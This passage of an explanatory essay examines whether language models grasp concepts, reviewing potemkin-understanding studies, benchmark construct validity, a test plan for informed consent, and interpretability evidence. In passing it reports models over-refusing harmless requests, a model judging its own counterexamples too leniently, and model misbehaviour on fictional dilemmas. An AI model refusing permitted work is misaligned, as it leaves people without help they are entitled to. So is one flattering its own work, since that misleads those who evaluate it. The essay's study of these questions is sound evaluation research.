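In another automated test, models wrote and answered new questions related to ones they had already got right, and then marked their own answers. They also marked versions in which they had been told to plant a subtle error. Their marks differed from the expected ones 31% of the time. The researchers call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, which seems too strong because a model that failed to plant an error, and then rightly found none, would also count as having misunderstood the concept.

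### Would people do any better?

The study has no human baseline. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that students memorise definitions to pass exams. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't people* notes that exams don't always reflect students' abilities. If some people can define a haiku but can't write one, then a correct definition doesn't establish understanding even in people.

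This objection weakens the formal argument more than the experiment. Even the LessWrong reply includes a guess that people would make errors less often than the models did. The reply also understates the models' error rates by halving all three, when only the classification rate had been doubled.

The answer key for the psychological biases is a bigger problem. Mancoridis and colleagues took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and had three psychologists vote on whether each writer showed a particular bias. The models' classification error rates were 31% to 41% for these biases, compared with 9% to 27% for game theory, where the right answer can usually be calculated. Some of the errors on biases may be reasonable disagreements about a stranger's state of mind. The psychologists could also see a definition of the bias while they voted, whereas the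 models were only asked whether the example was a true instance.

The argument and the experiment also differ in a subtler way. The formal definition classes any interpretation that differs from *f*\* on even a single text as a misunderstanding. Someone who understands prime numbers but takes 221 for one would then have potemkin understanding, unless we treat the answer as a slip and not as part of their interpretation. We would do that for a person, but the study counted every wrong answer from a model.

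### Tasks that ask for more than the concept

Some of the generating tasks were hard for reasons that had little to do with the concept. A model might have to write an example about friendship that used dialogue and contained the word "gravity". For Pareto optimality, it had to fill a three-by-three table with payoffs for two players so that exactly a specified number of the nine outcomes were Pareto optimal, meaning that neither player could do better without the other doing worse. In some versions, all eighteen payoffs also had to be different. Someone who understood Pareto optimality could easily get this wrong without working it out on paper.

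One of the listed conditions seems impossible to meet. It requires a symmetric game in which no payoff appears twice, even across players. But in a symmetric game, two players who choose the same action get the same payoff, so some payoff must repeat. Each model wrote only one symmetric game, so this problem can explain at most seven of the failures.

DeepSeek-R1's results suggest that these auxiliary factors mattered. It misclassified only 9% of the game theory examples but got 63% of its own games wrong. The 63% figure is rough because there was only one game per concept, but a poor grasp of game theory would have affected both tasks.

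Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, later separated knowing a rule from listing everything that satisfies it. They gave models a short list of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models were much better at judging whether each word fit than at listing all the words that did. Yet models that listed the words badly could write a short program that picked out almost exactly the right ones, so they evidently knew the rule. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.1 scored 0.259 higher at judging than at listing when it had to answer immediately, but only 0.008 higher when it could reason first.

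Reasoning helped less with another task, writing tests that accept correct computer programs and reject faulty ones. It reduced the gap from 0.274 to 0.096 for a Claude Opus model and didn't help GPT-5.1. There is no short rule for deciding which programs are correct, and concepts like consent are probably closer to program correctness than to double letters.

### Was this the models' best?

Mancoridis and colleagues report no search for better prompts, so their error rates are not results at best elicitation. A sceptic can reasonably say that the rates show only how seven models responded to plain prompts. An obvious test would be to put the model's own definition in front of it before each task. That would supply nothing the model hadn't already produced, so if the errors disappeared, the model must have been failing to use a definition it could already give.

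Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, ran a similar test on small models. They tested whether a model that recognises what a character in a story believes can also predict what the character will do. A model would show the gap if, for example, it recognised that a man doesn't know his car has a flat tyre but predicted that he'll phone a mechanic before he gets in. Llama-3.1-8B recognised the characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. A reminder about the mental state raised its accuracy at predicting behaviour to 63.2%.

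These questions have two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. At 28.9%, the model tended to choose the wrong answer, rather than merely failing to apply what it knew. The increase to 63.2% is large but leaves the model only modestly above chance. Saxena and colleagues take the recovery to show that the plain prompt understated what the model could achieve, but not that the model already had everything it needed.

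### Has the gap closed?

No one seems to have published a rerun of the Potemkin benchmark on models from 2026, so it's hard to say how far its error rates have fallen. In October 2026, van Duijn and colleagues still counted the study among the evidence that models' understanding in use is real but uneven.

The closest recent test is *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026), which gave 12 models engineering problems about a loaded steel beam or a spinning disk. In half of the problems, the load would make the beam collapse or the speed would make the disk burst, so part of the requested answer didn't exist. The models had to label each reply "solved" or "cannot solve".

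Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs, and GPT-6-Astra rejected 69. None of the three rejected a possible design. Slightly older models did far worse on the beams. Of 20 impossible beam designs, Opus 5 rejected one and Opus 4.8 rejected none, although both calculated the collapse load very precisely in a separate question. Some of their replies stated that the load was beyond the limit but still ended with "solved".

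This looks like potemkin understanding, but the format of the question may explain it. The question asked for four quantities but allowed only one label for all of them, and three of the quantities still had valid values for a collapsed beam. To test this explanation, Yang and Wang wrote 80 new designs and asked Opus 5 only whether the beam could carry the load or the disk could reach the speed. It rejected all 40 impossible designs and accepted all 40 possible ones. Opus 5 could evidently tell when a load was impossible, but the longer question did not elicit this ability.

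On this test, the best current models no longer show a gap between explaining the concept and applying it, and at least one older model had the judgment it seemed to lack. That's encouraging, but collapse loads have exact answers, so the result may not hold for concepts like slant rhyme or consent.

### Agreeing with oneself

It is hard to credit a model with a clear concept of a haiku if it contradicts itself about haiku. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked whether, conversely, more consistent models are more reliable. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts that the models had identified in benchmark questions. In each test, a model is asked to produce something with a certain property and then to judge whether the result has it. For example, it rewrites a multiple-choice question to make "none of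 the above" the right answer, then answers the new question.

Guessing produces agreement more often on some tests than on others, so they adjusted the scores:

adjusted agreement = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. The models averaged 0.89 when they gave an example of a concept and then had to recognise it, but only 0.40 on the "none of the above" test. GPT-5.2 scored 0.86 and 0.13 on the same two tests. GPT-4o, which had contradicted itself more than any other model in the 2025 study, was now close to perfect on several tests. A model's consistency with a concept evidently depends heavily on which concepts and tasks the evaluators choose.

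Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared models' consistency with how often they repeated mistakes from a collection of medical errors confirmed by clinicians. The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after allowing for their scores on a medical exam. Within a single model, however, greater consistency about a concept didn't predict more mistakes involving it. The comparison between models covered only ten of them, so some other difference between them could explain the result.

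The result is less strange than it sounds, because the person who thinks haiku go 5-8-5 will approve every haiku they write. A model that approved anything it had written would also agree with itself, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their measure doesn't fully separate this habit from real consistency. Self-agreement can show that a concept is stable, but someone else has to check whether it's the right concept.

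### Finding fault with a definition

An evaluator can also give the model a definition and ask what is wrong with it. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes 69 deliberately flawed definitions that every model in the study accepted. One definition of "conversation" omitted the words "between the user and the system". Reasoning models sometimes missed such a gap because they filled it in from their own knowledge of what the definition should have said.

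*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) had models test definitions of 20 concepts, including friend, game and consent, with counterexamples, as philosophers do. In each round, one copy of a model described a case that the current definition got wrong, and another copy revised the definition to handle that case. The first definition of a game was "an activity done for fun". A model's counterexample was a stressed professional poker player who is playing a game but not enjoying himself, and everyone who judged this counterexample accepted it.

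Claude Opus 4.5 and five people (the two authors and three philosophy graduate students) judged 60 counterexamples that Opus had written. The people accepted 32% on average. Opus accepted 60%, almost twice as many, but still rejected two in five of its own counterexamples. One disputed case was children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Four of the five people judged that this isn't a game, while Opus judged that it is and appealed to psychologists and game theorists.

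This does not show that Opus lacks these concepts, because the human judges hardly agreed among themselves. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of human judges scored between 0.10 and 0.38, while Opus paired with each of the same people scored between 0.23 and 0.46. Opus tended to favour the same counterexamples as they did but judged them more leniently, so an evaluator who used Opus as the only judge would get a very flattering picture of its counterexamples.

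Over 50 rounds with a mixture of models, the definitions grew from 11 words to 95 on average, but Opus's ratings of their accuracy stopped rising after the second round. Drucker and Mahowald didn't ask people to play the game for comparison, so we don't know whether philosophers would have done better at the same pace. They suggest that models may define lying, consent and knowledge fairly well just because philosophers have written so much about these concepts. That is a reason to be wary of a good definition of consent in particular.

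### Testing consent in more than one way

Each kind of task has its own ways of misleading an evaluator. For informed consent, they might include these:

| Task | How a model without the concept might pass | How a model with the concept might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Define it | Repeat a definition from its training text | Leave out a condition that it respects in practice |
| Sort cases | Look for signatures | Misread a case |
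| Write a case | Adapt a textbook example | Forget an unrelated condition, such as a required word |
| Edit a case to make consent invalid | Add heavy sedation every time | Change more than the instructions allow |
| Judge its own case | Approve whatever it wrote | Notice a slip, and so contradict itself |

Asking more questions of one kind does little to show whether a model is only sorting by signatures, because it could answer a thousand of them that way. Asking different kinds of question helps more, because signatures won't help a model write a definition, and a memorised definition isn't enough for it to edit a case. A model that did well on all five tasks without the concept would need several separate tricks that happened to agree.

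The evaluators in the consent example chose their prompt because it worked well for sorting, but it may not improve performance on the other tasks and may even reduce it. When Saxena and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B worked examples, its accuracy at predicting behaviour rose from 28.9% to 66.0%, but its accuracy at judging behaviour fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. Evaluators therefore need to look for a good prompt for each task separately before they call a difference between tasks a gap in understanding.

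If a gap remains, the model's mistakes may show where it comes from. Suppose the model sorts cases well, but when the evaluators ask for a case in which a patient signs a form without validly consenting, it describes a patient whose consent is valid. The evaluators can show this case to a fresh copy of the model without saying who wrote it. If the copy says that the consent is valid, the model probably went wrong in writing the case, as it did with "soft", and a chance to check and revise should help. If the copy says that the consent is invalid, the model has made the same mistake in two different tasks, and the evaluators should re-examine what the 96% was based on.

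## What would make a benchmark a valid test of a concept?

A benchmark has construct validity to the degree that evidence supports reading its scores as a measure of the property it is meant to measure. Writing and labeling a hundred case descriptions about informed consent doesn't by itself show that the resulting test measures a grasp of the concept. Psychologists have worked on how to establish construct validity for seventy years, because nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly and check a test against it.

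### Anxiety and sweating palms

Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) is the classic account of construct validity. Testers had often validated a test by comparing its scores with an outside measure, called a criterion. That is enough for an employer who gives applicants a block puzzle only to predict how well they will work, but not when no available criterion fully captures the property being tested. For example, evaluators could compare a model's verdicts on consent with those of a panel of doctors, but doctors can be wrong about consent too.

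Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. If the tester only wants to predict sweating, that correlation is enough. But if she says that X measures proneness to anxiety, someone can object that it might measure academic ambition, and she needs more evidence to answer. Suppose X also correlates 0.45 with how tense the students seem to their friends and 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt their thinking, but hardly at all with their career aims. Ambition is then a poor explanation, because ambitious students should differ from others in their career aims.

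Cronbach and Meehl call the expected relationships between a construct, other constructs and observations a nomological network. Researchers now call it convergent evidence when measures that should be related agree, and discriminant evidence when measures that should be unrelated don't. When a result doesn't fit these expectations, one of the measures or the theory of the construct could be wrong.

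*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares the nomological network account with two later ones. On Denny Borsboom's causal account, a test is valid only if the property it is meant to measure exists and differences in that property cause differences in scores. On the inferential account of Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, validity depends on whether the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from the scores. Freiesleben recommends nomological networks for language models because they don't require researchers to show that a model contains something corresponding to "reasoning", and they give more guidance than the inferential account on what the word means.

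This is sensible advice for someone who wants to describe and predict what models do. But to deploy a concept properly, a model must answer correctly *because* it grasps the concept, which is the kind of causal claim Borsboom has in mind. A model's scores could fit the network perfectly even if something other than that grasp produced them. Freiesleben accepts that correlations alone don't meet Borsboom's standard, but he points out that a real causal structure should produce such correlations. Evaluators can therefore use a benchmark to eliminate rival explanations one at a time, as the tester did with ambition.

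### What reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

Few benchmark designers have done much of this. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences that each introduced a language-model benchmark. Nearly all the articles were from 2020 to 2024.

| What the designers did | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
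| Gave some argument or evidence for the benchmark's validity | 53.4% |
| Compared it with other benchmarks for similar properties | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested, so about 59% of the benchmarks had either a contested definition or none. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) concludes from the same review that many benchmarks are "largely useless, misleading, and guilty of overselling claims". That conclusion is stronger than the numbers support, because someone can build a good test of arithmetic without explaining why it is good. The percentages are also approximate, since two reviewers reading the same article agreed only moderately. Psychologists haven't done much better. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few of them follow Cronbach and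 Meehl's recommendations and that the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked for convergent and discriminant evidence by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If reasoning benchmarks measure reasoning and knowledge benchmarks measure knowledge, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark, but often they didn't. Rankings on ethics benchmarks were more similar to rankings on capability benchmarks than to one another. Over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests, was easier to distinguish. Models that were good at refusing harmful requests tended to refuse too many harmless ones, so benchmarks for harmful-request refusal and over-refusal ranked models in nearly opposite orders.

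Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a general ability could help models on every benchmark and produce much of this overlap. Arm length and leg length are also correlated, but a tape measure held against an arm still measures the arm. Likewise, an ethics benchmark may still measure a grasp of ethics, but the overlap means that a high score could come from being good at tests in general. The designers need other evidence to rule that out.

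### Leaked answers, easy rules and bad marking

For a long time, SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of whether models could fix software. Each item contains a real program and a bug report, and automatic tests check the model's fix. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value. Epoch AI (2026), in *SWE-bench Verified*, gives two reasons: models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct fixes.

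The first fault raises scores and the second lowers them, so they could roughly cancel out, but they could also make each other worse. If an automatic test accepts only the original programmers' repair, a model that works out a different correct repair will fail, while a model that has memorized the original will pass. The score would then partly measure memory, even though every item is a genuine programming problem.

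A consent test is contaminated if the model has already seen its cases with their answers, but not if the model has only read a lot about consent. Bean and colleagues recommend checking for leaks and keeping some items secret. They discuss GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Models did significantly worse when researchers gave them new questions of the same kind, and leaked questions probably explain part of the difference.

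Fresh items don't help if a model can answer them without the concept. In one question from BBQ, a social bias benchmark, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ ranked models more like reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks. A company that reports only this score may therefore have shown that its model reads carefully, but very little about whether the model is biased.

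A test can also cover too little of the concept. Bean and colleagues mention the AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A score on it wouldn't predict how a model handles large numbers. Similarly, if every case of invalid consent in a test involves a patient who never heard the risks, a model could score 100% without recognising that threats also invalidate consent.

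Faulty scoring is common outside programming too. Desai and colleagues dropped four benchmarks that required free-text answers to match a key exactly. These benchmarks ranked models very differently from an earlier study, probably because of how the models formatted their answers. Desai and colleagues also compared benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and found that a shared scoring method predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did. Benchmarks scored by a language model mostly formed their own group. So two consent tests may agree because the same kind of marker scored both.

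Even an accurate score leaves out most of what a model did. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model compared pairs of correct solutions. Its judgments predicted how well the models that wrote the solutions would do on harder problems, with about a fifth of the squared error of predictions from the scores alone. The method was unreliable for the first reasoning models, which worked in an unfamiliar way, and it estimates general capability rather than grasp of a concept. Still, evaluators who have 96 correct verdicts on consent would probably learn a good deal from reading how the model reached them.

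Finally, a good score on a test is weaker evidence of a general change in a model when the training resembled the test. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways of making older Claude models behave better. Training a model on cases like those in one of their tests improved its score on that test but not its results on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite a different task.

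### Moral competence and its facsimile

Moral concepts are especially hard to test in models because people disagree about many of the answers and because the models' training data contains so much writing about them. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers et al., 2026) uses the term "facsimile problem" for the possibility that a model imitates moral reasoning without understanding it. The philosopher Joshua May, a co-author, explained the underlying distinction to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site. A model shows moral performance if it produces morally appropriate outputs, and it has moral competence if those outputs are based on morally relevant considerations. This is close to the difference between mere and proper deployment of a moral concept.

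The roadmap calls for adversarial questions that no model has seen before. One case involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. A model that reacts to the family words might condemn this as incest, although no relatives have had sex. According to May, evaluators should also change relevant and irrelevant details of a scenario, as in Harding and Sharadin's test for trying. For example, lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but most people make an exception for a surprise party. Whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday doesn't matter. Evaluators should vary the wording and answer format too, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form.

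No set of variations can rule out every possible imitation of a concept. But if a model changes its verdict on a lie when the lie is told to keep a surprise party secret, and doesn't change it when the lie is told on a Tuesday, the model can't be relying on a rule that ignores the lie's purpose.

Most existing tests don't meet this standard. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the ethical competence of language models. All but one asked for verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with a reference answer. Only 28 measured whether a model was consistent across similar scenarios or repeated questions, and just three tested whether it could tell when it needed more information. None checked whether the reasons a model gave were the basis of its verdict. Snoswell and colleagues also object that nearly all the scenarios came with the morally relevant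 facts already picked out, which they compare to doing 99% of the model's work for it.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, tried to test the part that these scenarios leave out. They gave moral problems to six models from 2024 and early 2025, and to members of the public. Everyone had to do five things:

- identify the morally relevant features of the situation
- say how important each feature was
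- explain why it mattered
- reach an overall judgment
- say what further information would help

Nearly 600 other people then compared the responses in pairs and chose the better one on each of the five points. In the first experiment, which used 12 scenarios from published research, no model did significantly worse than the public on any point. By the study's estimates, GPT-4o would beat the public at identifying relevant features about 58% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 53%.

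The second experiment used 12 new, unpublished scenarios that contained irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded language. Three of the six models were now significantly worse than the public at identifying which features mattered, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated chance of winning fell to 41%. None of the models differed significantly from the public in explaining why features mattered or in reaching a judgment.

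Kilov and colleagues conclude that tidy scenarios make models look better at moral reasoning than they are. That is plausible, but the new scenarios were unpublished as well as untidy, so some of the difference may be due to the old scenarios having appeared in the models' training data. Presenting each new scenario twice, once with the relevant facts highlighted, would help separate the two explanations. The comparison also favoured people, because the researchers used the best of several human responses to each scenario but only the first response from each model.

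A group of professional philosophers did no better than the public in the second experiment. Perhaps philosophers are no better at moral reasoning, or perhaps the assessors, who weren't experts, couldn't recognise when it was better. If they couldn't, their judgments of the models would be less informative too.

The models are also old, and the researchers didn't search for better prompts. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human, and invites readers to check by asking a capable model about any moral problem. The models' answers may well be better, but a good conversation shows only moral performance.

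### What does a high Conceptual Reasoning Index show?

A benchmark with "conceptual" in its name may sound like a more direct test. In August 2026, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combined three tests that Redwood Research and Anthropic had developed together. By conceptual reasoning they mean reasoning about questions that nobody can settle by experiment or proof, so that people have to rely heavily on argument. The index is a weighted average:

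index = 0.6 × LMCA + 0.2 × ACCoRD + 0.2 × DTBench

LMCA contains 1,461 arguments against positions in philosophy, decision theory, AI risk and other subjects. A model rates how good each argument is and is scored on how closely its ratings match those of experts. ACCoRD tests consistency. For example, a model shouldn't say that "A and B" is more likely to be true than A. DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions about unusual decisions, such as those in which someone can accurately predict the model's choice.

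Random guessing scores 0 on the index. The best possible score is about 91, because the human ratings in LMCA are so noisy that even an ideal rater would score only about 85 on that part. Every model ran at its highest effort setting. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in August, at 73.6.

A score like that doesn't show much about any one concept, or even about how the model did on each of the three tests. A model with 85 on LMCA, 100 on DTBench and only 13 on ACCoRD would also score 73.6, despite being barely more consistent than a guesser. A good LMCA score mostly means that the model agrees with one researcher, Emery Cooper, who rated nearly all the arguments. A model can get a good ACCoRD score by using the wrong concept consistently, like the student who thinks that haiku have a 5-8-5 pattern.

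DTBench comes closest to testing particular concepts, because its questions repeatedly use a few ideas, such as an accurate prediction of one's own choice. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of them correctly, which is good evidence that it can handle such decisions. To test whether it understands what an accurate prediction is, one could rewrite the questions so that the predictor is only guessing, and check whether the model's answers change where they should.

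The index could still be useful to someone testing whether a model has the concept of informed consent. If the test measures what it should, models that are generally good at judging arguments should also be better at explaining why a borderline case of consent is hard. That correlation would be a small piece of convergent evidence, but it wouldn't show which agreements a model counts as consent.

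### A test plan for informed consent

Bean and colleagues advise designers to begin by defining the concept. Suppose the evaluators are testing for the concept of consent and adopt an ethical standard with five conditions: the patient can make the decision, has heard the risks, understands them, is free from pressure and hasn't withdrawn. This standard doesn't require a signature, so a patient can consent by agreeing aloud.

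The evaluators then ask people who work in hospitals, dental surgeries and drug trials to write new cases, and keep these off the internet. Some cases should be long and untidy, such as two pages of ward notes in which the decisive fact is a single line recording that the interpreter left before the doctor explained the risks.

Most of the test consists of 200 minimal pairs, 40 for each condition. The two cases in a pair differ by one fact that changes the correct verdict. For example, a doctor explains the risks in English in both cases, but only one of the patients speaks English. Within a pair, either both patients sign a form or neither does. A pair counts as correct only if the model gets both cases right.

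Each case also has a second version with a change that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as a different day of the week or surgeon's name. In some of these versions, the operation goes badly instead of well, which shouldn't affect the verdict either because a bad outcome doesn't invalidate earlier consent.

The table shows how four invented models would do.

| How the model decides | Single cases correct | Pairs correct | Verdict unchanged by an irrelevant change |
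|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Looks for a signature | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Checks only whether the patient heard the risks | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| Applies all five conditions, with random slips on 4% of cases | 96% | 92% | 92% |

The signature rule does better on irrelevant changes than the model that applies all five conditions, because a simple rule is perfectly consistent. But it fails every minimal pair, so evaluators need to test both kinds of change. They should also report results for each condition separately. The third model passes all 40 pairs about hearing the risks and fails the other 160, and reporting that split would point to the rule it is using.

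The evaluators need to know whether mistakes come from poor reading. They can ask factual questions about the same cases, such as whether the interpreter was present, and questions about other concepts, such as whether the surgeon was negligent. If models' scores on consent always rise and fall with their scores on reading, the evaluators have no evidence yet that the test measures anything more specific than reading ability.

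Boundary cases, such as a 15-year-old who understands everything or a patient who says "I trust you, don't tell me the risks", need their own scoring. Twenty clinicians and ethicists could judge these cases independently. Where they disagree, the evaluators should accept either verdict and examine the model's reasons, since a model that treats every such case as obvious is missing a difficulty that experts recognize. The same experts should judge the ordinary pairs, and the evaluators should remove any pair on which they disagree.

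The test should also include tasks other than sorting, because the potemkin study found that models can do well at one task and badly at another. The model could be asked to write a minimal pair, or to repair a case so that the consent becomes valid. People should mark at least a sample of these answers, because a language model might mark them too generously.

Before running the final test, the evaluators should choose their prompt using separate cases and publish their predictions. They might predict that a model with the concept will get at least 32 of the 40 pairs right for every condition. This target allows for slips, since a model that errs at random on 4% of cases would miss it on one or more conditions less than 2% of the time. The evaluators should also say in advance what they will conclude if the prediction fails, because otherwise they will be tempted to blame the format after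 seeing the results. If a model gets only 20 of the pairs about pressure right, for instance, they might claim only that it recognises the other four conditions.

Someone outside the team should write one set of pairs after the evaluators have settled on the prompt. These could cover a situation the team never discussed, such as a patient who agreed to an operation by one surgeon but was operated on by another. The evaluators should predict the model's score on these pairs too, before reading them.

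## Can evidence from inside the model decide the matter?

Even if a model passed every part of that test plan, researchers would have seen only its answers. Anyone with the weights can also study what happens inside the model as it answers. This research is called mechanistic interpretability. Researchers can record every number the network computes, change some of them, and run the same case again, which is not possible with a medical student.

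### Reading information with a probe

At each layer of a network, the model's activity on a text is a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small separate program that tries to predict some fact about the text from that list alone. To probe for informed consent, evaluators would run a few thousand labelled cases through the model, record the activations at one layer, train the probe to separate valid from invalid cases, and test it on new ones. A linear probe, the simplest kind, calculates

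score = *w* · *x* + *b*

where *x* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights that the probe has learned, and *b* is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and adds *b*. A positive score means "valid". In geometrical terms, *w* is a direction, and valid cases lie further along it than invalid ones. According to the linear representation hypothesis, models store many concepts as directions of this kind.

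Suppose the probe is right about 94% of cases while the model, with the plain prompt, is right about 55%. The model may still lack the concept, because the probe learned from labelled cases and may have supplied part of it. Imagine that the activations record separately, as 1 or 0, whether each of the five conditions for consent holds. A probe that adds the five numbers and subtracts 4.5 gets a positive score only when all five hold, so it would sort the cases perfectly even if the model never put the conditions together.

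Researchers use control tasks to find out how much a probe can do by itself. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes controls that give words random labels, because a probe can do well by memorising which word goes with which label. For consent, the evaluators could train a second probe on an arbitrary combination of five facts, such as the patient's age and the day of the week. If it does as well as the consent probe, the 94% shows only that a probe can read the separate facts that make up consent from the model.

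A probe can also detect something that merely accompanies its target. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that a probe for grammatical category may be detecting which word is present, and getting the category right only as a result. A probe for consent could likewise be detecting signatures.

Even when a probe reads the right information, the model may not be using it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on trials where a model had given a wrong answer. In one setting, the probe recovered the right answer from the final layer 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance.

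### Othello-GPT

To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers change that information inside the model and watch the output. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Each move in Othello must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but the model produced legal moves even in games that began with an opening the researchers had left out of training. A quarter of all possible games begin with that opening.

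Li and colleagues trained probes to read the state of each of the 64 squares from the model's activations. Linear probes did badly, but more complex ones had error rates as low as 1.7%. A sceptic could say that the complex probes were computing the board state rather than reading it from the activations. Beckmann and Queloz illustrate this worry with a climate model in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. A clever enough program could locate jet streams in the climate model's numbers, but nobody would say that the climate model understands jet streams.

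Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes work almost perfectly when trained to detect "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". The first linear probes had failed because the researchers were looking for the wrong concept.

Both teams also altered the activations that represented a disc, so that the model's internal board differed from the real one. The model then began to make moves that were legal only on the altered board. This is much better evidence than a successful probe. If the model had not been using its internal board, changing it would have made no difference, and if the intervention had only disrupted the model, the new moves would probably have been illegal on both boards.

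The model seemed to rely on its internal board less towards the end of a game, when few empty squares are left. Nanda and colleagues suggested that simple rules of thumb take less computation at that stage. If they are right, a model can use a concept for part of a task but not the rest, and evaluators who had tested only the middle of games would have overestimated how much the model relied on its internal board. Othello is also far simpler than consent, since every square has one of three states and there is never any dispute about which.

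### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

A probe finds only what researchers thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder starts without a list of concepts and searches for features, which are directions that the model itself seems to use. Models appear to store more features than they have neurons by letting these directions overlap slightly, so a single neuron may take part in dozens of unrelated features. To separate them, the autoencoder, which is a second network, learns to reproduce the model's activations through a much larger middle layer, with a penalty that pushes nearly all of that layer to zero. Each unit in the middle layer should then stand for one feature, which researchers identify by looking at the texts that activate the unit.

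In 2024, researchers at Anthropic used this method to find millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages. It reached its highest values only when the bridge was present, so it wasn't a feature for bridges or landmarks in general. Fixing the feature at ten times its normal maximum made Claude describe itself as the bridge.

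Beckmann and Queloz consider this good evidence for something like a concept, because one internal state brings together many descriptions of the same thing and also affects the model's output. The experiment shows that the feature can control Claude's output at ten times its normal strength, but it doesn't show how much Claude relies on the feature to answer an ordinary question about San Francisco. Suppressing the feature and checking whether Claude can still answer questions about the bridge would test that better.

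It must also be possible to misapply a concept, a requirement philosophers call the normativity condition. On the functional view, Claude's description of itself was such a mistake. Beckmann and Queloz discuss how a feature could get its function from training, which keeps internal states that help with prediction, much as natural selection kept hearts that pumped blood. But the function then comes from the feature's history, which nobody can determine from the activations.

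Researchers still disagree about how reliable sparse autoencoders are. These tools can split one concept into several features, merge one feature into another, or pick up statistical accidents. A search for the concept of consent might find separate features for signed forms, polite agreement and hospital paperwork, and it could be hard to say whether any combination of them amounted to the concept.

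### Several mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz place features at the lowest of three tiers of understanding:

- conceptual understanding, in which a feature connects different appearances of the same thing
- state-of-the-world understanding, in which the model connects features into facts and, as in Othello-GPT, keeps track of changes
- principled understanding, in which the model replaces many memorised facts with a compact procedure that generates them

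Their main example of the highest tier is the small network that learned to add as if on a clock with 113 hours. Nanda and colleagues found that it treats each number *a* as a rotation through *a*/113 of a full circle and adds two numbers by combining their rotations. For 55 + 71, the combined rotation passes the starting point once and stops at 13, the correct answer. One circle gives almost the same score to 12, 13 and 14, so the network uses several circles that turn at different speeds. Only the right answer scores well on all of them.

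Large models are less tidy and can use several mechanisms for one task. To add 36 and 59, a version of Claude 3.5 used one mechanism that put the total at roughly 92 and others that computed the last digit, which together gave 95. Beckmann and Queloz call a language model a "motley mix" of mechanisms, in which memorised answers, shallow shortcuts and general procedures run in parallel. The better mechanism doesn't always determine the output. Researchers have found a circuit that handles the logical form of an argument correctly, but mechanisms that respond to the plausibility of the content can outweigh it. The model is then less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being "vegetations" than one about apples being fruit.

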